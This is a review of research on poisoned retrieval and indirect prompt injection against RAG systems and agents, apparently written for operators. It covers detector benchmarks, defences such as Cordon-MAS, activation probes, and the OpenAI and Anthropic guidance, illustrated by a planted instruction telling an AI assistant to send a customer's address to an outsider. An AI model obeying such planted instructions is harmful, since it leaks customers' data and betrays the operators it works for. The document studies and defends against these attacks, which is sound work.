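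The table shows how often two of the six models agreed with the medical evidence when given one document and a neutrally worded question.

| Document | GPT-5, COVID-19 | GPT-5, other health | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 | GPT-4.1, other health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 81.6% | 86.3% | 88.9% |
| Helpful | 94.8% | 98.7% | 95.3% | 98.2% |
| Harmful | 80.2% | 43.4% | 70.3% | 37.7% |
| Most damaging adversarial set | 31.1% | 2.6% | 19.2% | 4.4% |

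GPT-5 answered most of the questions correctly without any document, but when given one adversarial document on a general health question, it almost always failed to give the right answer. This suggests that a model's size and prior knowledge are not enough to protect it. However, the score counts only replies that give the correct answer, so a refusal or an expression of doubt is scored the same as dangerous advice. The study therefore shows how often false documents prevented a correct answer, but not how often the models abstained.

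Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better because developers had trained them more heavily on that topic. But the two groups of documents came from different collections, so the COVID-19 documents may have been less persuasive. Either way, a shop can't expect a model to have been specially trained on its returns policy.

The team tested mixtures of documents only with GPT-4.1. In one test, users asked general health questions whose wording leaned towards the right answer. With one false document from the most damaging set, GPT-4.1 was right 1.7% of the time. Adding a helpful document raised this to 39.1% if the helpful document came first and 45.0% if it came second. The team concludes that helpful evidence offers protection. It does compared with the false document alone, but GPT-4.1 did much better with no documents, answering 92.5% of these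 questions correctly.

They also conclude that the order of the documents hardly matters, since the error ranges mostly overlap. But in all three comparisons they describe, the model did 6 to 8 points better when the helpful document came second, so there may be a small effect.

With ten passages, the balance of true and false evidence mattered most. When eight were helpful and two were false, GPT-4.1 was nearly always right. When eight came from the most damaging set and two were helpful, it was right 4.35% of the time on general health questions, even if the user leaned toward the correct answer. These samples were small, since 4.35% matches one right answer out of 23.

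The team also had a standard reranker choose the ten passages from their full collection. About 94% of the passages it chose for the general health questions were adversarial, and GPT-4.1 answered 13.0% of the neutrally worded questions correctly. Adversarial documents made up about 77% of the collection, a larger share than an ordinary collection would have. But the reranker increased that share, which is a reason to doubt that relevance ranking will filter out false pages.

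A customer's wrong assumptions can also make the answer less accurate. Without documents, GPT-4.1's score on general health questions fell from 88.9% to 66.7% when the user's wording assumed the wrong answer. A helpful document raised it to 93.0%. A customer who writes "I have 90 days, right?" may therefore get a worse answer than one who asks how long she has, especially if the search misses the policy page.

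### When sources disagree

Finding both 30 days and 90 days gives an agent evidence that something is wrong, which it would not have if it found only the false page. Its next step should depend on why the pages disagree. *ConflictRAG* (2026), which proposes a method for detecting and resolving conflicts, distinguishes among factual conflicts, conflicts caused by changes over time, and differences of opinion. If the 90-day page is last year's policy, the agent can use the newer one. If two reviewers disagree about whether a jacket runs small, it can report both opinions. If two current official pages give different periods, it should say so and refer the customer to staff.

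Two documents that seem to conflict can both be right if they answer different readings of a question. *ConflictRAG* detected conflicts for about 68% of the queries in AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions. The shop might allow 30 days for clothes and 90 for furniture, in which case the agent should ask what the customer bought.

Models do not reliably report such disagreements. *ConflictScore* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-Mini, GPT-5.4-Nano and Qwen3-32B on 100 questions for which a web search had found passages on both sides. Each model had to use those passages to write a three-paragraph report on the question's main subject. Some prompts did not mention disagreement, and others told the model to balance the evidence. The balancing instructions helped only modestly, and the models still often committed to one side. This task is more open than a customer's question, and a report that omits one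 side may still be accurate. The largest models of 2026 might do better than these three.

The form of the evidence can also matter. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested Qwen3-8B with evidence from both ordinary text and a knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked entries. The model gave exactly the right answer 76.3% of the time when the two sources agreed. This fell to 52.4% in one of the two conflict settings and to 7.6% in the other. A single score for handling conflicts can therefore depend heavily on how the tester created the conflicts.

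### Noticing a contradiction and repeating the false claim

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cordon-MAS* that telling a model to look for contradictions before it answers is an unreliable remedy, because the model can notice a contradiction and still repeat the false claim. They call this the monitoring-control gap.

They tested the idea with DeepSeek-Chat on 100 questions, half from Natural Questions and half from SciFact, a set of scientific claims to verify. An attacker had planted false documents among the results. They prompted the model to check for contradictions, ignore suspicious claims and lean towards "I don't know" if the documents disagreed. Another language model then judged whether each answer endorsed the planted claim. In a separate check of 100 answers, it agreed with human annotators on 98.

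The prompt reduced endorsements from 34% to 24%. Yu and colleagues report that the model noted contradictions in its written reasoning but still endorsed these claims, and they treat the remaining 24% as direct evidence of the gap. They do not report how often the model noted a contradiction, or how many endorsements followed one. A model may also notice that two documents disagree and then trust the wrong one, which is a mistake of judgement rather than a failure to act on what it noticed. To tell these apart, a tester would need to count the cases in which the model calls the planted claim false in its reasoning but endorses it in its answer.

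The paper also reports that the model replied "I don't know" to 82% of the attacked questions, which is hard to reconcile with the 24%. The paper's rules count such a reply as rejecting the claim, yet the two shares add up to 106%. Either some replies fell into both groups or the paper calculated the figures differently.

The gap is still plausible, since *AbstentionBench* found a similar one with missing evidence. Yu and colleagues also tried making the decision in a separate step. The model first classified the documents as safe or dangerous, then answered from memory if it classified them as dangerous. Endorsements fell to 10%, but like Setiawan's checks, this method is weak when the model's memory is poor.

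### Keeping retrieved text away from the writer

Cordon-MAS, the defence that Yu and colleagues propose, goes further and never shows the retrieved text to the model that writes the answer. It divides the work among four roles, all played by the same language model in the main tests:

1. An extractor reads the documents and turns them into short claims, each with a subject, a relation, an object and a source.
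2. An auditor compares claims from different documents and rejects the risky ones.
3. A gate decides whether the remaining claims are sufficient, insufficient or in conflict.
4. A writer answers from the approved claims alone.

The auditor calculates a claim's risk as

R = I × (1 − S)

where I is how much the answer would change without the claim, and S is the share of claims about the same subject in other documents that agree with it. Both run from 0 to 1, and the auditor rejects any claim with R above 0.65. If a false 90-day claim has an influence of 0.8 and no support, its risk is 0.8, so the auditor rejects it. If three-quarters of the related claims agreed with it, its risk would be 0.2 and it would pass.

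In the main test, on 241 questions from five datasets, Cordon-MAS endorsed the planted claim 2.1% of the time, compared with 27.5% for an ordinary RAG system and 14.3% for RobustRAG, the voting defence. But Cordon-MAS answered only 60% of questions when nobody had planted anything.

However, its answers were more accurate. On the three datasets where the team checked correctness without an attack, their figures imply that Cordon-MAS answered about 56% of all questions correctly and 12% wrongly or only partly correctly, compared with about 60% and 40% for ordinary RAG. If partly correct answers count as wrong, Cordon-MAS scores higher at any penalty for wrong answers above about 0.15.

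The protection is less certain than the main result suggests. On a fresh sample of about 100 SciFact questions, the same design endorsed the planted claim 46.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% on the original 50. Adding a check against the model's own knowledge reduced the rate on the new sample to 26.5%, compared with 65.3% for ordinary RAG. Yu and colleagues consider the larger sample more reliable and attribute the difference to planted documents that supported one another. The SciFact results for ordinary RAG also differ between tables (43%, 54% and 62%) that list the same model and random seed, so small differences between methods mean little.

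The team also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The full system averaged 6% endorsements in these runs, compared with 29% without the gate and 41% without the auditor. The 41% figure is higher than the 27.5% and 22.2% that ordinary RAG recorded in its two main runs, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that the protection comes from keeping raw text away from the writer. The extractor can pass on a false claim in a few words, and the writer, which is instructed to rely on approved claims, no longer sees the surrounding text that might have shown the claim was false. Most of the benefit seems to come from checking claims against other sources before the writer sees them.

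That check has the same limits as voting across passages. When Yu and colleagues planted several documents that supported each other, 70.3% of the false claims got past the auditor. The auditor would also reject the true 30 days if only the shop's policy page gave that period, because it gives the same high risk score to true and planted claims that strongly influence the answer but have no support elsewhere. Yu and colleagues suggest giving the auditor each document's source, but have not tested this.

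## Tests of detectors for injected instructions

Cordon-MAS compares retrieved claims with one another, whereas a detector estimates how likely each retrieved text is to contain a planted instruction. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system can drop the text, cut out the suspicious part, run a second check or stop the task. Many detectors have high published scores, but the same detector can catch nearly every injection in one benchmark and almost none in another.

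### Three kinds of detector

The type of detector that needs the least compute is a small text classifier. Its developers train it on harmless and injected examples, and it gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, usually flagging anything above 0.5. Many of these classifiers have only a few hundred million parameters, so an operator can run one on everything the agent reads. Most classify the text without access to the user's request.

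A second kind is a judge, a general language model whose prompt contains the user's request and one retrieved text. The prompt asks whether the text tries to make the assistant do something the user did not ask for. A tester can turn the reply into a score by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the two possible answers:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

A judge model that is given the customer's question about returns is more likely to flag a request to email the shop's customer list as out of place. But this requires running a model with billions of parameters on each text.

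The third kind uses a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. In *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from the idea that an instruction changes the state of the model processing it, even when the instruction is inside a document. They feed the text to Llama 3.1 8B and take two measurements at the fourteenth of its 32 layers. The first is the hidden state at the last token, a list of 4,096 numbers that reflects the whole text. The second is a gradient, which measures how changes to the layer's parameters would affect the probability that the model replies "Sure" to the text, a typical response to an instruction. A small neural network uses both measurements to classify the text.

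Wen and colleagues trained this network on only 200 texts, half of them with inserted instructions. It classified 99.6% of texts correctly on test data similar to the training data. On news articles with instructions from BIPIA, a benchmark for indirect injection, its accuracy was 96.9%, compared with 44.7% for prompting a language model to look for hidden instructions. Accuracy fell to 68.6% when the method used a version of Llama that had not been trained to follow instructions, which supports the idea that the method detects how the model responds to a command. Screening documents with this method cut the success rate of BIPIA's attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo from 33.6% to 0.12%.

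We can't tell from these figures how often the shop would get a false alarm, because accuracy combines false alarms with missed attacks and the paper doesn't report them separately. The paper's harmless texts were encyclopaedia and news articles, which seldom tell the reader to do anything, whereas a returns policy consists mostly of instructions. A detector trained to find any instruction might flag "Pack the item in its original box", even though it is meant for the customer.

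### Detection and removal in early 2025

*Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already reported false alarms on unfamiliar documents. The researchers inserted instructions with phishing, advertising and propaganda aims into documents from two question sets, SQuAD and TriviaQA, and found that existing tools did poorly. Llama 3 8B, prompted to act as a detector, flagged 2.6% of the clean SQuAD documents but 76.1% of the clean TriviaQA ones. A classifier from the company Protect AI caught under 1% of the plainest injections and did better only when the attack used one familiar kind of wording.

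The team then trained three detectors of its own on SQuAD documents. All three caught at least 90% of the injections in TriviaQA documents, regardless of the attack method or where the instruction appeared. None of them flagged a clean SQuAD document, but they flagged 11.1%, 12.4% and 27.3% of the clean TriviaQA documents. Training on TriviaQA instead cut that rate to 0.2% or less, so the detectors had raised false alarms mainly because the text was unfamiliar. TriviaQA's documents are scraped web pages with repeated titles and leftover markup, unlike the fluent prose of SQuAD's paragraphs.

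Chen and colleagues also tried to remove the injection and keep the rest of the document. The simpler of their two methods splits a flagged document into sentences, classifies each one and deletes those it flags. With one of their detectors, this removed between 95% and 99% of the injected instructions. The filter did little damage to clean documents, since Llama 3 answered 78.0% of questions correctly with it and 77.8% without it. Removing sentences could solve the shop's problem of a page that contains both the returns period and a planted instruction, but it fails if the detector deletes the sentence that gives the 30 days.

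Some false alarms come from particular words. *InjecGuard* (2024) introduced the NotInject test set to measure these. The paper selected 113 words that appear much more often in attacks than in ordinary prompts, and used language models to write harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. A harmless sentence like "Please ignore our previous email about your refund" might set off a detector. On NotInject, *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that Granite, a general safety model, flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one trigger word and 10.6% of those with three. Two other models, LLaDA-Guard and ShieldGemma, flagged none. Operators also need to know how many attacks a detector catches, because one that never flags anything gets a perfect score on NotInject.

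### Replaying the correct tool calls

The detector developed alongside NotInject, now called PIGuard, was meant to reduce such false alarms. But NotInject consists of short prompts, while an agent's detector mostly reads records, lists and confirmation messages. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors and two judges on this sort of text.

It is hard to get tool outputs whose labels are certain. Liu used AgentDojo, which tests whole agents in simulated banking, office, messaging and travel applications and provides the correct sequence of tool calls for every task. A program made those calls without a language model, producing 339 tool outputs from 97 tasks. All of them were harmless because no attack was present.

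For the injected outputs, Liu placed one of AgentDojo's attacks in every part of the simulated data that an attacker could write to, then repeated the same calls. An output counted as injected if it differed from its clean version and harmless if it was identical. Liu had first tried searching the outputs for the exact attack text, but AgentDojo reformats text when it writes an output, so the search missed every instance of one type of attack and labelled those outputs harmless. A detector that correctly flagged them would have been marked as raising false alarms.

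Liu did the same with τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a retailer and an airline. Its 675 tasks produced 1,533 harmless outputs. τ-bench includes no attacks, so Liu inserted instructions from another benchmark, InjecAgent, into product names, which a marketplace seller could edit. The third test was BIPIA, which inserts instructions into emails, tables and answers to programming questions.

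The main measure is the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate. *PromptShield* (2025) had already shown why a detector's default threshold can mislead. At its default threshold, Prompt Guard, an early detector from Meta, caught 22.8% of attacks and flagged about 3% of harmless text, which *PromptShield* describes as too many false alarms for practical use. Liu set each threshold on the same harmless texts used in the test, which slightly favours the detectors.

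The table shows false alarms on AgentDojo and detection rates on all three benchmarks. For AgentDojo, it uses the first of Liu's two sets of attacks. The first two columns use each detector's default threshold, and a task counts as blocked if the detector flags any of its harmless outputs. The last three columns show the share of injections caught at a 1% false positive rate.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged, AgentDojo | Harmless tasks blocked, AgentDojo | Caught, AgentDojo | Caught, τ-bench | Caught, BIPIA |
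|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prismor-1.5B | 6.5% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| Qualifire Sentinel | 0.9% | 3.1% | 61.1% | 21.9% | 4.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (22M) | 0.0% | 0.0% | 60.9% | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| Judge (Qwen2.5-7B) | – | – | 57.4% | 54.3% | 14.9% |
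| Judge (Llama-3.1-8B) | – | – | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% |
| TestSavant-L | 3.2% | 10.3% | 27.8% | 24.5% | 16.3% |
| JasperLS | 78.5% | 97.9% | 23.4% | 18.7% | 4.9% |
| Sentinel v2 | 2.1% | 7.2% | 20.8% | 68.7% | 20.2% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 28.9% | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 53.6% | 9.5% | 2.9% | 36.0% |
| ProtectAI v2-small | 12.1% | 34.0% | 7.6% | 30.1% | 1.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
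| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 12.4% | 0.7% | 23.3% | 0.4% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

PIGuard is the best detector on BIPIA, where it catches 95.1% of injections, and one of the worst on AgentDojo, where it catches 2.1% at a threshold high enough to let nearly all harmless outputs through. At its default threshold, it catches 73.1% of the AgentDojo injections but also flags 20.0% of the harmless outputs. The threshold has to be so high because some harmless outputs, including a one-line message confirming a password change, get the highest possible score.

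PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of the harmless AgentDojo tasks, ProtectAI v2 69.1% and JasperLS 97.9%. ProtectAI v2 flagged only 0.5% of web pages and 1.2% of business emails, so tests on ordinary writing would not have revealed this problem. A shop that tests a detector on its policy pages should therefore also test it on the records its order system returns.

Formatting explains some of the false alarms. When Liu removed the field names from AgentDojo's outputs, PIGuard's false-positive rate at the default threshold fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and it caught about as many injections as before. This improvement is easy to make, but PIGuard still caught only 3.0% of injections at a 1% false-positive rate.

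All these tests use fixed attacks, so they overstate the protection against an attacker who adapts to the detector.

### Why the rankings do not transfer

Liu compared the rankings with Kendall's τ (no relation to τ-bench), a statistic that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. For detection, τ was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo and 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. A detector that beats another on BIPIA therefore has about a 50% chance of also beating it on AgentDojo. Between AgentDojo and τ-bench, the chance is about 64%. With only fifteen detectors, a correlation of 0.28 could be due to chance, but the data don't rule out a moderate relationship.

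False-positive rates were more consistent across the two agent benchmarks. The detectors' rankings by false-positive rate had a correlation of 0.67, so about 84% of detector pairs came in the same order on both. This is useful to an operator, who can measure false-positive rates using only harmless outputs, which any working agent produces in large numbers.

To explain the detection results, Liu searched the training data of the two detectors whose developers had published enough of it. PIGuard's training data contains 1,116 inputs from BIPIA, including the emails, tables and code around the attacks. BIPIA splits its attacks into a training half and a test half. PIGuard's developers properly used only the training half, and Liu's main results use only attacks from the test half. But both halves come from the same generator and go into the same kinds of document, so PIGuard's 95.1% measures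 how well it does on text much like its training data.

PIGuard's training data also contains 53 of InjecAgent's 62 attack instructions, but as short prompts instead of parts of tool outputs. On τ-bench, where every injected output has the same form, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs carrying one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of those carrying one of the other nine. Training on an instruction did not help PIGuard detect it when the surrounding text was unfamiliar.

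Horizon-Labs was the best detector on both agent benchmarks, and Liu found none of the benchmarks' attacks in the training data he or she checked. Its developers trained it on instructions planted in documents and tool responses. Liu concludes that a detector works on text with the same form as its training data. The results for the two audited detectors fit this conclusion well, but those for the others fit it less well. Sheltron's developers also trained it on agent inputs, yet it caught 95.2% of injections on τ-bench and only 20.1% on AgentDojo. Prompt Guard 2 and Prismor report no such training, but they caught about 70% on AgentDojo. Liu suggests that Prismor did well because AgentDojo's attacks address the model openly, much as attacks typed by users do. Liu searched the training data only for exact copies of the attacks, so paraphrases could have been missed.

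*When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) found a similar problem with classifiers that read activations. The classifiers did worse on a dataset left out of their training than on new examples from the datasets they had trained on. Of the 17 datasets, six contain only attacks and five contain only harmless text. A classifier that learns to recognise which dataset a text came from can therefore label most of the collection correctly without learning what an injection is.

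### What the planted instruction asks for

Detection also depends on the attacker's aim. BIPIA includes instructions to do an unrelated task, instructions that change how the assistant answers the user's question, and attacks on code. Apart from PIGuard, the original Prompt Guard caught the most unrelated-task instructions, at 39%, and no other approach caught more than 20%. Sheltron caught 87% of the instructions that change the answer but only 16% of one type of code attack.

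Liu gave the judges the user's request, but they still did no better than the best classifiers. The Qwen judge caught 69% and 61% of the two types of code attack but only 1% of the instructions that change the answer. Liu had prompted it to check whether the text was an attempt to make the assistant perform actions or tasks that the user had not asked for. An instruction to answer the customer's question differently may not seem like an unrequested action or task. A broader prompt might catch more of these instructions, probably with more false alarms, but Liu tried only one prompt.

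Every injected instruction in AgentDojo tells the agent to take an action, so a detector's high score there is weak evidence that it would catch an instruction to recommend a paid returns service in the agent's answers. This matters for a shop whose agent mostly answers questions.

### Reading the question with the passage

A small classifier can also take the user's question into account. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a model with about 0.5 billion parameters to read the question and the retrieved passage together. The model writes a short explanation, then labels the pair safe, suspicious or malicious. A larger model wrote and labelled the 5,233 examples, and a second large model labelled them again without seeing the first labels. The two models agreed on 95.0% of the examples, and Rai trained the detector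 only on those.

On 659 test examples from the same source, the detector caught 99.4% of the malicious passages and flagged 2.6% of the safe ones. ProtectAI's classifier, which read only the passage, caught 88.8% and flagged 7.0%. The original Prompt Guard caught 90.0% but flagged 69.0%.

Rai also wrote pairs of passages that share one sentence, which is ordinary documentation in one passage and an attack in the other. For example, an instruction to delete earlier output belongs in a disk-utility manual but not in a news story. Rai's detector labelled both passages correctly in 75.0% of the pairs, compared with 54.2% for ProtectAI's classifier. Rai treats this as the most direct evidence that a detector should read the question and passage together. But the rest of the passage also differs within each pair, so a detector that isn't given the question can still tell the two apart, as ProtectAI's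 often did.

Removing the question is a better test of what it adds. When Rai did this on the main test set, the detector still caught 98.7% of the attacks, and false alarms rose only from 2.6% to 3.8%. Most of these attacks can therefore be recognised from the passage alone. Pairing passages with unrelated questions raised false alarms to 8.5%, so the detector does use the question, but mainly to avoid flagging harmless passages.

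Liu got worse results when adding the user's request to Sheltron's input. The share of harmless τ-bench outputs that Sheltron flagged rose from 4.4% to 69.7%, and it caught fewer injections on both agent benchmarks at a 1% false positive rate. Sheltron accepts the request as input, but its developers do not document this use, so it may not have been trained to use it.

Rai's detector was also tested on 300 false passages from the PoisonedRAG benchmark that contained no instructions. It flagged 2 of them (0.7%). Before training, the same model flagged 14.3%, so training it to detect instructions seems to have made it less likely to flag anything else.

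### What the internal signals respond to

A detector that reads the agent's activations needs almost no extra compute because the agent computes them anyway. The simplest version is a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the hidden-state values just before the agent acts. Researchers usually test probes on runs that contain an attack, comparing the moment after the agent reads the injection with other moments in the same runs.

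*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) showed that a detector can pass this test without looking at the model. A simple formula fitted to seven facts about the conversation, such as the number of steps so far and the length of the latest tool output, had an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.98, close to the probes' 0.97 to 1.00. In AgentDojo, injections tend to arrive at predictable points and make the output longer, so a detector can identify them from position and length.

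A fairer comparison uses the same moment in a run of the same task without an injection. At the default threshold, ordinary probes flagged a median of 80% of these clean moments across six open models. They also flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack and 90% of harmless instructions to human readers, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Kale and Vishwanath then added clean moments and such harmless notices to the training data. In applications the probes had seen in training, the three rates fell to 17%, 11% and 33%. Even the retrained probes might therefore flag many of the instructions in a returns policy.

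With a threshold that flags 1% of normal outputs, the new probe also caught more of the attacks that had fooled the agent, 95% compared with 79% for the ordinary probe. Most of this gain came from a better way of fitting the probe, which reached 91% without the new data. In unfamiliar applications, the two probes caught about the same share, 82% and 80%.

Methods that read activations also differ in which attacks they detect. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026) of the security company Operant AI compared five such methods on attacks that succeeded and attacks that the model ignored. *PIShield* (2025), which trains a linear classifier on the hidden state of the prompt's last token, had an AUROC on a Qwen model of 0.898 for ignored attacks but only 0.637 for successful ones. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention shifts from the user's instruction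 to the document, was better at detecting successful attacks, with 0.949 compared with 0.691 for ignored ones. A single overall score hides this difference. An operator removing planted text from a collection needs to find both kinds of attack, but the successful ones matter more for deciding whether to trust the agent's next reply.

Attention Tracker's good result may not carry over to agents. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kawasaki and Lee, 2026) found that Attention Tracker did little better than chance on AgentDojo with most of the model families tested. The paper attributes this to long, structured tool outputs, which draw attention away from the user's instruction even when they are harmless. The AgentDojo test had only 51 examples and used older, smaller models, but *PIShield* also reports very high false-positive rates for Attention Tracker on long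 documents, which supports this explanation.

### How many alarms are real

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms if injections are rare. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the texts the shop's agent reads contains an injection, and the detector has a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 texts, 100 are injected and the detector catches 80 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless texts. Only 80 of the 1,079 alarms, about 7%, are real.

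In general, if a share b of all texts is injected, the share of alarms that are real is

b × TPR / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

If injections were ten times as common, about 45% of alarms would be real. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would have almost the same effect. The shop can't control how often people attack it, so the false-positive rate is the number to work on.

An agent that declined to answer after every alarm would over-refuse in most cases. Under the earlier illustrative figures for trust in a source, a flagged page that is 93% likely to be honest gives the agent about a 0.89 chance of a right answer, above the threshold of 0.8. This counts only the harm of a wrong answer. If the agent can also issue refunds, obeying a planted instruction could do far more harm, so the agent has good reason to delay any action until the alarm has been checked.

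A second detector can check the alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, it confirms 64 of the 80 real alarms and about 10 of the 999 false ones. About 86% of the confirmed alarms are then real, but the two detectors together catch only 64% of injections. In practice, two detectors will often flag the same harmless text, so the second will remove fewer false alarms than this.

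The first detector also determines how many outputs need a follow-up check. Kale and Vishwanath assumed that 1% of tool outputs carry an attack and that each follow-up check takes one second. At the default threshold, their ordinary probe would send 315,000 of every million outputs for a follow-up check, which would take about 88 hours. The retrained probe would send 74,000, which would take about 21 hours.

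False alarms also add up within a task. If the agent reads 20 harmless outputs and each has a 1% chance of triggering the detector, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

This assumes that the errors are independent, which they probably aren't. In Liu's test, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of harmless AgentDojo outputs, and tasks had an average of 3.5 outputs each. Independent errors would block about 70% of tasks of that length, but PIGuard blocked 59.8%. Some of the gap may come from differences in task length, and some from errors that cluster in certain tasks. Clustering lowers the share of tasks that fail but makes the failures more predictable. If the detector flags the format of the shop's order records, every request about an order will fail, however often the customer tries again.

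## Trials of whole agents that meet injected instructions

A detector can flag planted instructions, but the agent must still decide what to do next, and some agents read such instructions without a detector. Trials of whole agents check whether the agent finished the user's task and whether the attacker got what they wanted.

Suppose the customer now asks the shop's agent to check the returns period and open a return for her. The policy page lists a 30-day period, but it also contains an instruction for AI assistants to send the customer's address to an outsider. The agent could ignore the instruction and finish the task, work from a copy of the page with the instruction removed, stop, or pause and ask someone.

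### The case for and against each response

If the agent ignores the passage, the customer gets everything she asked for. The agent tells her 30 days, opens the return and sends nothing to the outsider. Ignoring the passage works best when the rest of the page is trustworthy and the agent can reliably recognise that it should not obey the passage. The main objection is that this relies on the model the attacker is trying to mislead. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the trickery that fraudsters use on people, rather than simple commands to override earlier instructions. A passage disguised as a routine step in the returns procedure may not look like an attack.

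Removing the injected passage protects even a model that readily follows injected instructions, because the model never sees the text. Removal works best when the passage is separate from the sentence that states the 30-day returns period. But a detector has to find the passage first, and it may delete the returns period too. Removal can also hide evidence that the page is less trustworthy, so the software should tell the agent that it removed something and where.

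Stopping makes most sense when the next action would be harmful and hard to undo, such as sending a customer's records to a new address. But it leaves undone a task that the agent could often have completed safely. Stopping halfway can also create new problems for the customer, as in the earlier cancelled-flight example.

Asking is best when the instruction might be legitimate and the person knows whether it is. OpenAI explains on its page about prompt injections that ChatGPT does a limited form of this by asking users to approve certain links before it visits them. But people stop reading requests they see too often. The person in the conversation may also be the wrong one to ask. A customer can say whether she wants her address sent somewhere, but she can't say whether the shop's policy page is genuine. The agent should ask the shop's staff about that, and at night it may have to wait for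 an answer.

The agent can also combine these responses. It could tell the customer 30 days, open the return, and report the strange passage to staff. Only the part of the task that depends on the suspicious instruction has to wait.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to do

In their published guidelines for model behavior, OpenAI and Anthropic both say that models should not treat instructions in retrieved pages as commands.

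Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text have no authority by default. The model should treat any instructions in them as information. A user or developer can delegate authority to such text, however, and sometimes does so without saying it. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature probably wants it to follow the project's own notes for contributors. The October 2025 edition therefore tells the model to judge each instruction it finds:

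- Ignore it if it is clearly unrelated to the task.
- Follow it if the user clearly intended it and the risk is low.
- Ask if the user might have intended it but it could have serious side effects.
- Otherwise, proceed on a best guess and state the assumption prominently in the final answer.

OpenAI's examples mostly show the model finishing what it safely can, and this list does not include declining the whole task. In one example, a user pastes an article and asks for a summary to send to colleagues, without noticing a planted request to search the user's email for private data. The model should write the summary, point out the request and not act on it unless the user asks again. In another, the model is checking whether someone qualifies for a tax credit and finds a page with instructions to send her personal details to an unknown website. It should keep looking for a better source and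 then answer her question.

The agent should pause when the user has asked it to follow the suspicious text. OpenAI gives the example of an employee who tells the agent to carry out the security procedures on a company wiki page, which an attacker has edited so that the procedures weaken the company's defences. The agent can't complete the task without following the page, so it should explain what looks wrong and ask for confirmation before it changes anything.

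OpenAI also warns against requiring confirmation for trivial actions, because users could get into the habit of approving everything. To help the model decide without asking, OpenAI recommends that developers describe how trustworthy each tool is. The shop could do this by telling its agent who can edit each source.

OpenAI published a revised edition of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new edition is organised around five values, beginning with fidelity to human intent, and adds explicit guidance on supporting human oversight. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thezvi compares the two editions closely and finds that the ranking of authority is "fundamentally unchanged" and that third-party manipulation is newly listed as one of three main sources of risk.

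The principle about controlling side effects, such as sending emails or deleting files, has changed from one that nobody could override to a default that users can explicitly override, which affects when an agent should pause. thezvi regrets the change but relays an assessment from Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's models, that it makes no functional difference, given what users could already authorise. An operator who wants the agent to confirm every refund would be safer building the confirmation into the refund tool than relying on the model's defaults.

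Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) classes search results, documents and tool results as "conversational inputs". Claude should treat instructions in them as information. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should not follow them directly, but it should consider their presence when deciding how to act. This fits the earlier calculation, in which finding a planted command lowered the agent's trust in the page. The same rule covers replies from other copies of Claude working on parts of a task, so a planted instruction gains no authority when one of them repeats it.

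Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic does not provide a list of responses. It generally prefers good judgement to strict rules, but accepts that rules make more sense when errors would be serious or when a lack of firm commitments would encourage manipulation. Injection seems to meet both conditions. Anthropic gives Claude a fairly firm rule about authority and lets it judge how to respond. It also says that doing nothing is not automatically safe, and that the risk of being too cautious is just as real as the risk of being harmful.

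Both documents describe intended behavior. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that, according to OpenAI, its current models do not fully reflect the new edition. Anthropic gives a similar warning about Claude. Only trials can show how often a model follows these rules when an attacker tries to make it break them.

### Three scores for one agent

In AgentDojo, whose tool outputs Liu used to test detectors, each attacked case pairs a user's task with an attacker's goal. A program then checks the state of the simulated application to see which of the two the agent achieved. This gives three scores:

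- Task success without attack is the share of users' tasks that the agent completes when nobody has planted anything.
- Task success under attack is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task without side effects that the attacker wanted.
- Attack success is the share of attacked cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

The last two don't have to add up to 100%, because an agent that stops, loses track of the task or runs out of steps has failed the user without helping the attacker.

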